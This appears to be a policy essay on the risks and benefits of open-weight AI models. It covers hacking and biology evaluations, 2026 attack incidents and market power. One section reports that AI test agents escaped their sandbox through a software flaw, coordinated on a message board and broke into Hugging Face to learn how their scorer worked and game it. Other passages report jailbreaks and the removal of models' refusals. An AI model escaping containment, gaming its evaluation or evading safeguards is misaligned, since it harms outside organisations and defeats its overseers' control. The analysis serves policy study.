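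GLM-5.3's own refusals did little to limit this. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated trials with simple techniques that failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Two of the three techniques rely on access that Claude's API doesn't offer, so the comparison reflects Z.ai's decision to publish the weights as much as the quality of its refusal training. Vonk reports that the most thorough method cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing time, and that an experienced team might need only $1,200. That is far more than it costs to remove a small model's refusals, but only one person has to pay it, because modified copies can be shared. Such copies were online within days of the release.

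Moonshot's own test put Kimi K3.1 Pro far ahead of Kimi K3, but by the time Moonshot published the weights in November, attackers already had GLM-5.3. The baseline for judging the added risk was therefore GLM-5.3, and the difference between it and Kimi K3.1 Pro may be modest. Judged this way, each release can look acceptable even though open models went from producing no complete exploits to producing several in one summer.

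### The replies from defenders of open models

Nathan Lambert, who compiles the list *Open Language Models*, argues that warnings about open weights after Mythos was announced rested on two errors. In 4o4-ai's summary, he says critics treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed and assume anyone who downloads the weights can get the same results without the necessary computing power and tools.

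The tests support part of Lambert's point about tools. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, and the Japanese institute got almost nothing from it until staff fixed their settings. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research before it could attack each version for $1,000. But attackers can rent the hardware, and once somebody has built the tools, others can copy them as easily as the weights. The initial cost therefore protects better against the first attacker than against later ones.

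His point about the gap can support either side. The British figures confirm that the gap isn't fixed, but so far it has narrowed. A government that planned its defences around the old lag of six to ten months would have had too little time.

Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to a few closed-model companies, according to Baptista and Chen. Alongside GLM-5.3 it released OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws, traeai reports. A small team gains more from this than a large bank, which can probably get approved access to a closed model anyway. A small team can also afford the model, since the Japanese institute's run of 41 exploit tasks would have cost about $680 at Z.ai's rates.

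Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too, but their own example of defence is a closed model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. This shows that defenders can gain a lot from restricted access, but we can learn little from it about the small teams that weren't invited, for whom Z.ai's argument is strongest.

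Finding a flaw is also only part of a defender's work. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that manual checks of 759 crashes in the original CyberGym study confirmed only nine new vulnerabilities, or about one for every 84 crashes. An attacker can stop at the first useful flaw, but a defender has to keep looking, fix each flaw and get the fix to users. A cheap scanner may therefore give a two-person team more work than they can handle.

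The Firefox attacks exploited the same delay between writing a fix and delivering it to users. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then release them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but the model needed less than two days. A Lawfare article makes a broader argument, calling it "an unwinnable battle" to keep dangerous models from bad actors and urging governments to strengthen their own systems instead. But strengthening those systems takes time, so keeping the models from bad actors for even a few months is useful.

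### Biology

Tests in biology measure real danger less directly than tests in hacking. An evaluator can run an exploit and see whether it works, but nobody can safely or legally check whether a model's instructions would produce a dangerous virus. Evaluators use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems, and have to guess how much a model that answers them well would help with real work.

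OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, introduced a way to test an open model's worst case. Developers ordinarily test the version they intend to publish, whose refusals can hide its capabilities. Before releasing the weights, OpenAI's researchers did what an attacker might do and fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, and separately at hacking.

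Zhang reports that on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which were already open, did about as well, so the release added little risk beyond that of existing open models. OpenAI thought it might slightly increase what open models could do in biology. But the baseline was already high, as the best open and closed models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

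This method creates a conflict of interest because the company that wants to publish the model also carries out the test attack. A half-hearted attack would make the model look safer. Outsiders can repeat the experiment once the weights are public, but by then nobody can reverse the release. An independent evaluator with access before release would solve both problems.

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the tests don't measure the model's ability in biology. GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI used only prompts and didn't remove the model's refusals, so the results show the least help a determined user could get.

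General science scores give a rough idea of the abilities those refusals might conceal. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview, a gap smaller than the margin of error. The two models were much further apart at hacking. Open models may therefore be closer to the frontier in scientific knowledge than in carrying out a long attack. But nearly every leading model passes this exam, so it can't reveal differences in harder skills, and it is weak evidence of skill in laboratory work.

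Testing may not give a clear answer, even to a developer with full access to its own model. Zhang notes that in February 2026, despite extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that publishes weights must decide under the same uncertainty and can't tighten the safeguards later.

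Uplift trials could reduce the uncertainty about how much AI helps novices, who are central to the fear that it will let many more people make biological weapons. Researchers would ask people without training to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills, and compare those who have the model with those who don't. To measure the marginal risk of an open release, the comparison group should have everything people can already use, including older open models and the public versions of closed ones. A trial that gives the comparison group only the internet measures what AI as a whole adds, which may be far more than the new model adds.

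Such trials also need many participants, because few novices succeed at difficult laboratory work. If a share p₁ of one group succeeds and a share p₂ of the other, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without the model and 10% with it. The formula then gives about 430 people per group. With only 50 in each, researchers would expect two or three successes against five, which could easily happen by chance. A small trial that finds no significant effect is therefore compatible with a model that doubles a novice's chances.

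## Incidents of 2026 and what each one shows

Real attacks provide much of the evidence that capability tests leave out, because attackers choose real targets and defenders try to stop them. But attacks are harder to interpret than tests, because nobody can rerun an attack with a different model to see whether it would still have worked, and the public record contains only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to report.

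### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models it hosts. Its staff detected the intrusion partly through a language model that sorts security alerts. They couldn't tell which model was behind the attack, but thought it might be a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

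OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. To measure the models' maximum capability, it had weakened their refusals and switched off the usual filters. The agents had no direct internet access in the test environment, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their program packages, then broke into Hugging Face to look for information about the test.

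OpenAI had several earlier opportunities to catch this, according to its technical report of 26 August. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package software. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator control of it, took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents then found another way out and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

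Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the prototype. OpenAI never intended to release that prototype, so a rule that applied only to releases, open or closed, wouldn't have covered it.

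OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and mostly to one week, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they marked. One reader on the forum LessWrong still objected to calling the work independent, because the investigators need OpenAI's goodwill to examine the next incident. Others criticised the narrow scope and the use of GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, since a version of it had taken part in the attack. The findings about the agents' behaviour rest on more than a thousand transcripts, far more than outsiders usually see. But the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which is the question that matters most for the dispute over closed labs.

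Supporters of tighter control of AI and supporters of more openness have both cited the breach. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited it as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Their bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, which a developer can do only on servers it controls. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded instead that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

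Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the most direct case for openness in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). He wrote that a closed model had launched the attack, that guardrails had stopped other closed models from helping the defenders, and that an open model had then helped them. He concluded that open models "actually make cyber defense easier and thus increase safety".

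The attack gives this conclusion little support. It is poor evidence about the guardrails on closed products, because OpenAI had turned them off. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but outsiders haven't confirmed this. The same failure could also happen in open development, because any developer that tests a powerful hacking agent has to contain it, even one that plans to publish the weights. The breach does show that a lab's model can harm other people even if the lab hasn't released it.

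Ng's argument about the defence is stronger. The attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events, and commercial models blocked requests to analyse it. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials left its systems. But Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than Ng. It advised defenders to choose and test, before an emergency, a model they can run themselves, and said this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The case is also weak support for publishing the weights of frontier models, since GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the best closed models.

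A vetted-access scheme could have met much of the same need. OpenAI had one, Trusted Access for Cyber, which Resilient Cyber describes as offering a more permissive model to approved defenders. Hugging Face joined only after the attack. If it had joined earlier, its staff could probably have analysed the log with an OpenAI model. But they would also have been sending live credentials to OpenAI, and nobody at Hugging Face knew at the time that OpenAI's agents had stolen them.

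### Access that changes for everyone at once

A closed model can quickly become unavailable, as happened a month before the breach. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, American export controls applied after a jailbreak forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from public use. Anthropic later restored the model with a filter against the jailbreak technique.

Z.ai happened to launch GLM-5.2 on 13 June, with open weights due a week later under a licence that imposes almost no conditions. TensorFeed, an AI news site, wrote of GLM-5.2 that "no letter ever written can put it back in the bottle", and contrasted it with a frontier model, presumably Fable 5, that a federal letter could switch off in an evening.

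People who favour closed models can point out that the recall worked. The government had one company to deal with, the company could stop serving the model, and the repaired version reached every user. None of this would have been possible with published weights. Advocates of openness can answer that the recall also cut off users who had done nothing wrong, and that businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had no say. A business running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware would have carried on as before, though with a less capable model.

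Neither argument establishes whether the restriction was wise. To judge that, we would need to compare what attackers would have done with the jailbroken model while it was unavailable against what everyone else lost. Fable 5 was also still new. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for two years would be much more disruptive, so a government might hesitate longer even if the danger were greater.

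A second dispute about central control concerned the Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised, which let the company silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be training rival systems. An export restriction is obvious to the people it affects, but someone who gets a poor answer from a hosted model can't easily tell whether the question was too hard, the company changed the model or a hidden policy took effect. This is a serious problem for AI researchers, because a model that performs worse on certain experiments can distort their results.

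Downloaded weights reduce this problem because the file stays the same, so a researcher can repeat a question a thousand times with small variations and publish the method for others to check. But a developer could still train a model to do worse on some topics and release it without saying so. Anthropic dropped its policy after researchers objected, which suggests that users have some influence over a closed lab, though they can only object to limits they know about.

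### Whether closed labs can keep their weights

The case for keeping models closed depends on their staying closed, and two security incidents made public in October 2026 bear on whether they will. In one, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said that their AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said had exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for rewarding people who report flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

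On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

Both incidents suggest that a determined outsider or an employee may get past some of a leading lab's defences, and advocates of openness have long cited such cases as evidence that secrecy fails. But they don't show that either could have taken a model. Labs can protect weights separately from salary records and meeting rooms, and a file of a terabyte or more takes longer to copy and is easier to notice as it leaves. Nobody is known to have stolen weights in either incident, but that is weak evidence that nobody could. Cathedral's researchers wanted to expose a weakness, whereas a foreign intelligence service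 would have more time, more money and strong reason to stay hidden.

A recording of executives discussing a new training method could help a rival catch up even without the weights. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into several parts of the company's research infrastructure before and during the attack on Hugging Face. Labs now have to guard against the models they are testing, as well as the human spies and hackers that most discussions of leaks focus on.

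### Misuse that developers can see

A closed developer's best argument is that it can watch how people use its models. The standard example is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Hackers whom Anthropic identified with high confidence as backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions in each attack. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Over about ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

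If the group had used downloaded weights, no developer could have seen the requests or closed the accounts. But one guardrail failed before another worked. The hackers got Claude to cooperate, and they had already entered some networks when Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic also published few technical traces that other security teams could check, so outsiders had to trust most of its account, and they can't tell from one success how many campaigns the company has missed.

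Attackers' later use of Claude suggests that monitoring has gaps. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, describes four groups active between May and August 2026. Their victims included health-care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. The groups relied largely on versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, and all four got around the models' safeguards. Two had little technical skill but still broke into several targets. In October, the security company CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous over the next year (Geller, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, 2026).

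CrowdStrike could study these groups because all four had carelessly left their servers open to anyone on the internet, which is also how the public learned of them. Anthropic may have noticed some of them on its own, but the attackers were able to run campaigns on a hosted model for long periods, so they were evidently not supervised closely enough.

### Why the record is lopsided

A company that hosts a model has a log of the requests when someone misuses it, but when someone misuses a downloaded model, the only log is usually on the attacker's own machine. Victims rarely learn much about the model because they see only the commands that reach their systems. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't identify the model until OpenAI, which had its own records, came forward. If a criminal had carried out the same attack with private copies of an open-weight model, the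 case might still be unsolved.

This detection bias means that a count of known incidents can't show which kind of model attackers use more. The true number of campaigns is roughly

recorded campaigns ÷ share of campaigns in which someone identifies the model

Suppose, using invented figures, that a year's record contains 30 campaigns that used hosted closed models and 6 that used downloaded open ones. If investigators identify the model in 30% of campaigns with hosted models but only 3% of those with downloaded models, the true totals are 100 campaigns with hosted models and 200 with downloaded ones. A reader of the record would think closed models were the larger problem, although twice as many campaigns used open models. Nobody knows the actual percentages, so any such correction would be uncertain.

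CrowdStrike's four groups are a partial exception. An exposed server reveals a downloaded model as readily as a hosted one, so the preference for Claude in that sample isn't simply a result of relying on Anthropic's logs. But four groups is a very small sample, and it may miss attackers who run their own models if they are also more likely to secure their servers. Most of the activity also predates GLM-5.3, which was far better at hacking than earlier open models, so attackers' preferences may have changed since.

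The record is also incomplete for closed models, because developers decide which cases to disclose and may keep embarrassing ones private. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to publicise cases that involve AI.

Use of open-weight models can also be logged, because many people run them through a hosting company, which can keep records just as a closed lab can. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organisations with commercial models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. A person approved each step while the agents carried out the intrusions. The security firm SOCRadar found 8,257 messages from 133 sessions in a directory the criminals had left exposed. Someone on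 the hosting side could in principle have spotted these attacks, but would have had to read any logs and act on them.

### Black October

These gaps in the record make it hard to judge how far open models contributed to "Black October", a wave of serious software flaws and attacks that peaked on 21 and 22 October 2026. The best-known flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026) lists several more, including a maximum-severity flaw that had been in the programming platform GitLab since 2014. The hosting company Zeabur announced it would close after attackers compromised 321,810 accounts.

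Some of these events had causes that can't be blamed on AI models. eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites, had protected its certificates with trivially weak keys, one of which was the number 4. A researcher says Claude, a closed model, broke them with a single request. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) includes a set of Linux flaws that became public because someone posted them in the wrong group chat. A rise in disclosures may also mean that defenders are finding more flaws, and readers can't tell from a disclosure whether a person, an open model or a closed one found the flaw unless the finder says so.

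Several attacks that month used ARTEX, an open-source program that directs a team of AI agents through a break-in and that security professionals can use to test their own networks. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers stole data from financial institutions. Le Fil IA reports that Microsoft attributed a breach of the software company ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that used ARTEX against the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. In some cases the group gained privileged access in under three hours. But ARTEX is a framework, not a model, so its use alone doesn't show whether the attackers used an open or a closed model.

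A larger campaign comes closer to implicating an open-weight model. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to a Chinese-linked group that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. It also notes that no government or victim has confirmed the findings. CrowdStrike recovered the agents' transcripts because the attackers' control server intermittently exposed them.

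In another case, on 25 October, someone used PHP2Shell to take over 25 servers, including three in a network affiliated with the American government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the security company Dream suspects a Chinese-linked attacker. On the attacker's systems, Dream found Claude Code, which uses closed models, and a hacking tool set up to use the open models DeepSeek and Kimi.

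| Attack | Models that investigators found | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups, May to August (Bot Mutiny) | Largely Claude, also DeepSeek | Whether the groups would have managed with either one alone |
| Ransomware affiliates (The Hacker News) | Commercial models through OpenRouter | Whether they were open-weight, since OpenRouter offers both kinds |
| Espionage against more than 200 organisations (CrowdStrike) | DeepSeek and another commercial model | Whether the group ran downloaded weights or used a hosted service |
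| PHP2Shell attack on 25 servers (The Hacker News) | Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi | Which model, if any, wrote the attack code |

In the espionage case, it matters a great deal whether the group used a hosted version of DeepSeek or ran its own copy. If it used a hosted version, a closed model with equally weak supervision might have served it as well, and publishing the weights made little difference. If it ran its own copy, it did what critics of open release fear. Attackers also seem willing to mix models. Restricting open ones might have inconvenienced the people behind the PHP2Shell attack, but they would still have had Claude Code.

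Investigators didn't name GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model for hacking when the wave began, in any of these attacks. Attackers may have made little use of it, or they may have run it on their own machines and kept those machines secure. In the second case, detection bias would hide the cases that matter most.

Just before the wave, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. He described warnings of unprecedented harm from current open-weight models as a falsifiable prediction that was likely to fail.

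In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by this but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" understated the disruption for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period, and that some people in AI safety deserved more credit for predicting instability without predicting catastrophe. He still thought others had exaggerated, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Lambert saw technology companies having to work much harder to keep their customers safe, but he did not see public infrastructure failing. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, for instance, would work only on people who visited a malicious website.

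His distinction is useful, and the known events of October fit the milder description better. But a month or two is a short test, because attackers need time to build tools around a new model and victims of espionage often discover it long afterwards. The warnings are therefore harder to disprove in practice than Lambert suggested, since quiet misuse of a downloaded model would look much like no misuse.

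In his original argument, he also compares two different points in time. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived in August, trusted organisations had spent months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in critical software. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before that work began. If GLM-5.3 did less damage than people feared, the delay may be part of the reason.

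## Evidence on who gains power when weights are released

Delaying an open release may give defenders time, but it also leaves the strongest models with the companies that trained them. Advocates of openness say that publishing the weights spreads this power, but it affects some kinds of power much more than others. A few companies can dominate the use of AI, the ability to modify models, the ability to train new ones, or the hardware that runs them for millions of people.

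| What can be concentrated | While the model is closed | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The developer sets the price and can refuse customers | Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and others can choose between hosting companies |
| Modification | Customers get only the settings and fine-tuning that the developer sells | Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can change the model |
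| Training | Only organisations with a lot of compute can build a frontier model | The same is true, though others can start from the published model |
| Running at scale | The developer and its cloud partners control the hardware | Cloud companies still control most of it and can earn money from the model |

### The closed labs' share of business use

According to a widely quoted figure, three closed providers account for 88% of American businesses' use of AI models through APIs. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) credits the figure to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, one of the three. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote *Open-weight AI*, works for Reflection, which develops open models and competes with all three providers.

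For *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), the venture capital firm Menlo surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American companies. It asked how much of their work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and checked the result against published accounts. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Open models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese open models had only 1%. Another venture capital firm, a16z, put OpenAI's share at about 56%, so it is unclear which closed lab leads.

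Menlo's survey dates from November 2025, before Kimi K3 and the latest GLM models, and covers only the United States. It also estimates money spent, which understates the use of cheap models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that open models generate one in every four tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). If he is right, and an open model costs 30% as much per token as a closed one, then open models' share of spending is

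(0.25 × 0.3) ÷ (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75) ≈ 9%

which is close to Menlo's 11%. The two figures are therefore compatible, even though one makes open models look marginal and the other makes them look important.

Individual developers use open models much more than Menlo's companies do. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August were open-weight. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, while many large companies buy directly from a lab. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, also found that projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than projects with closed ones. The obstacle developers named most often was hardware cost.

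### Lower prices and who can undercut whom

Mozilla found on 1 September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. An open model could come within two points of Claude Fable 5 for 30% of the price. These are list prices per token, so the saving on a finished task is smaller if the cheaper model needs more tokens or attempts.

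Some companies have already switched from closed models to open ones. Frank reports in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, replaced Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek's V4 Flash to save money. He also mentions a start-up founder whose personal AI bill fell from $800 a month to nothing, though that presumably excludes the cost of a computer to run the models.

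Open weights also limit what a developer can charge later. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. A customer who objects can use the same model through another host, whereas a closed lab's customer would have to change models and perhaps rebuild software that depends on the old one.

Competition between hosts can reduce the profit on an open model, but it can't do much about a shortage of chips, and no host can charge less than its hardware costs for long. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median rental price for the newest generation of AI chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The mix of chips on offer changed over that time, which may explain part of the rise.

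### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters should take up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The hosting company Hyperstack measured the files at 1.56 terabytes. They are larger because some parts of the model use more bits and the compressed parts need extra numbers to scale them. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, less than 4% of the total. This reduces the computation but not the memory needed, since the next token may use different parameters. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold less than 2% of the model.

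The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, say in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) that the model "can barely fit" on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Such a server has 2.1 terabytes of memory, which leaves about half a terabyte for the text the model is working on. The British retailer Scan lists one for about £540,000 on its page for the *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System*. It is easier to rent the chips, which Thunder Compute (2026) found priced from $7.10 to $17.80 an hour each in October. Hyperstack also got the model running on 32 older H100 chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 chips, which makes sense for a company serving many customers at once.

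| Hardware | Memory | Rent per hour | Rent per month of 730 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 chips | 2.1 terabytes | $57 to $142 | $41,000 to $104,000 |
| 32 H100 chips | 2.6 terabytes | $64 | $47,000 |
| 64 B300 chips | 16.8 terabytes | $454 to $1,139 | $332,000 to $832,000 |

These prices don't include the engineers who keep the system running. Moonshot's own service charges $15 per million tokens of output. At that price, the cheapest eight-chip rental pays for itself only if the chips produce about 3.8 million tokens an hour, or more than 1,000 a second, day and night. Moonshot also charges $3 per million tokens of input, so the threshold is lower for tasks with long inputs. In vLLM's tests, a single user got at most 370 tokens a second, on twice as many chips of a similar generation. Running the model privately therefore saves money only for organisations where many people use it steadily.

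Someone who wants privacy or freedom from filters, rather than lower costs, can rent the cheapest server for about $1,360 a day. A university department, a newsroom, a criminal group and even some individuals could afford that. But *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that the cost of running open-weight models leaves them "inert for most users", who depend on commercial APIs. Smaller models partly solve this problem, but Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index.

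Because most people will use Kimi K3 through a host, Moonshot keeps some control over it. Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot's previous licence, for Kimi K2, only required very large businesses to display the model's name. Kimi K3's licence goes further by requiring a separate agreement with resellers that earn more than $20 million a year. The blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. In August, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3 services, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*.

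Governments can also restrict hosting more easily than downloads. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened in July to sanction Chinese companies that copy American models. Truth on the Market explains that placing Moonshot on the American export blacklist wouldn't stop anyone in the United States from downloading a free file, but that restrictions on services and transactions would probably survive in court. If hosting were banned, people who can afford their own servers could still use the model, but almost everyone else would lose access.

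### What people have done with open models

Open weights do more to help people modify a model. Tully and colleagues report that the programming company Cursor built its internal model on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for the AI features its customers see. Neither company had to train a large model from scratch or get Alibaba's permission for each change. Still, *If open source is to win, it must go public* points out that developers often keep the data and methods behind their later rounds of training secret, so an outsider may struggle to match the original developer's quality.

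Small open models also help people whom closed labs have little commercial reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal because the model runs on the phone itself. The Swiss public consortium that trained a national model controls both the training and the resulting model.

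None of these projects needed a frontier model. They are strong evidence for permitting small and specialised open models, which hardly anyone opposes, but weak evidence for releasing the weights of frontier models. The Māori project is also an example of a community gaining power by restricting what others may do with its data.

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists in AI, argues in the Journal of Democracy article *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that these models help dissidents keep their plans private. A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends those plans to a company, which may have to hand them to a government or may have them stolen by a spy. If the model runs on the dissident's own laptop, the plans stay there. Running it also doesn't require a credit card from a bank the company trusts, which many people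 under authoritarian rule don't have.

The privacy argument is sound only for models that an activist can run at home. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need. A dissident who uses a larger open model through a host has to trust that host instead of a closed lab. Gladstein also lists software that activists have made with AI, including online museums for political prisoners and apps for the families of jailed dissidents. These projects show that AI helps activists, but a closed model could have written the same software, so they don't show how much open weights added.

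Authoritarian governments gain too. Gladstein writes that they, and China above all, use AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale. China can train its own models, so published weights probably matter more to governments that can't. Such a government can afford a £540,000 server, while the activists it watches can use only what runs on a laptop. Publishing weights may therefore help the activists more if the model is small and the government more if it is very large. Nobody appears to have measured which side gains more overall.

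### Who trains the next open model

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can keep using and modifying it, but the model becomes outdated. Few organisations can afford to train a successor, and those that do decide whether to release its weights. Konwinski, who wants universities at the frontier, admits that it "has outgrown any single university". Collaborative training over the internet is still far behind the frontier.

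In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi asks who will pay for open models when training them takes far more hardware and energy than developing ordinary open-source software. Closed labs may indirectly pay part of the cost. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Moonshot denied that the model owed its performance to distillation. If Kratsios is right, open models partly depend on investment by the companies they undercut, and would improve more slowly if those companies stopped spending.

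Chinese state support may be another part. Artzi thinks outsiders probably can't tell how far Chinese labs depend on subsidies, or how far the subsidies serve government policy. This affects users everywhere, because Chinese companies built seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's August top ten. Beijing can't withdraw weights already downloaded, but it could presumably tell Chinese companies to stop publishing new ones. Kostanyan also warns of censorship in Chinese models and wants other countries to develop their own, which his employer has a commercial interest in.

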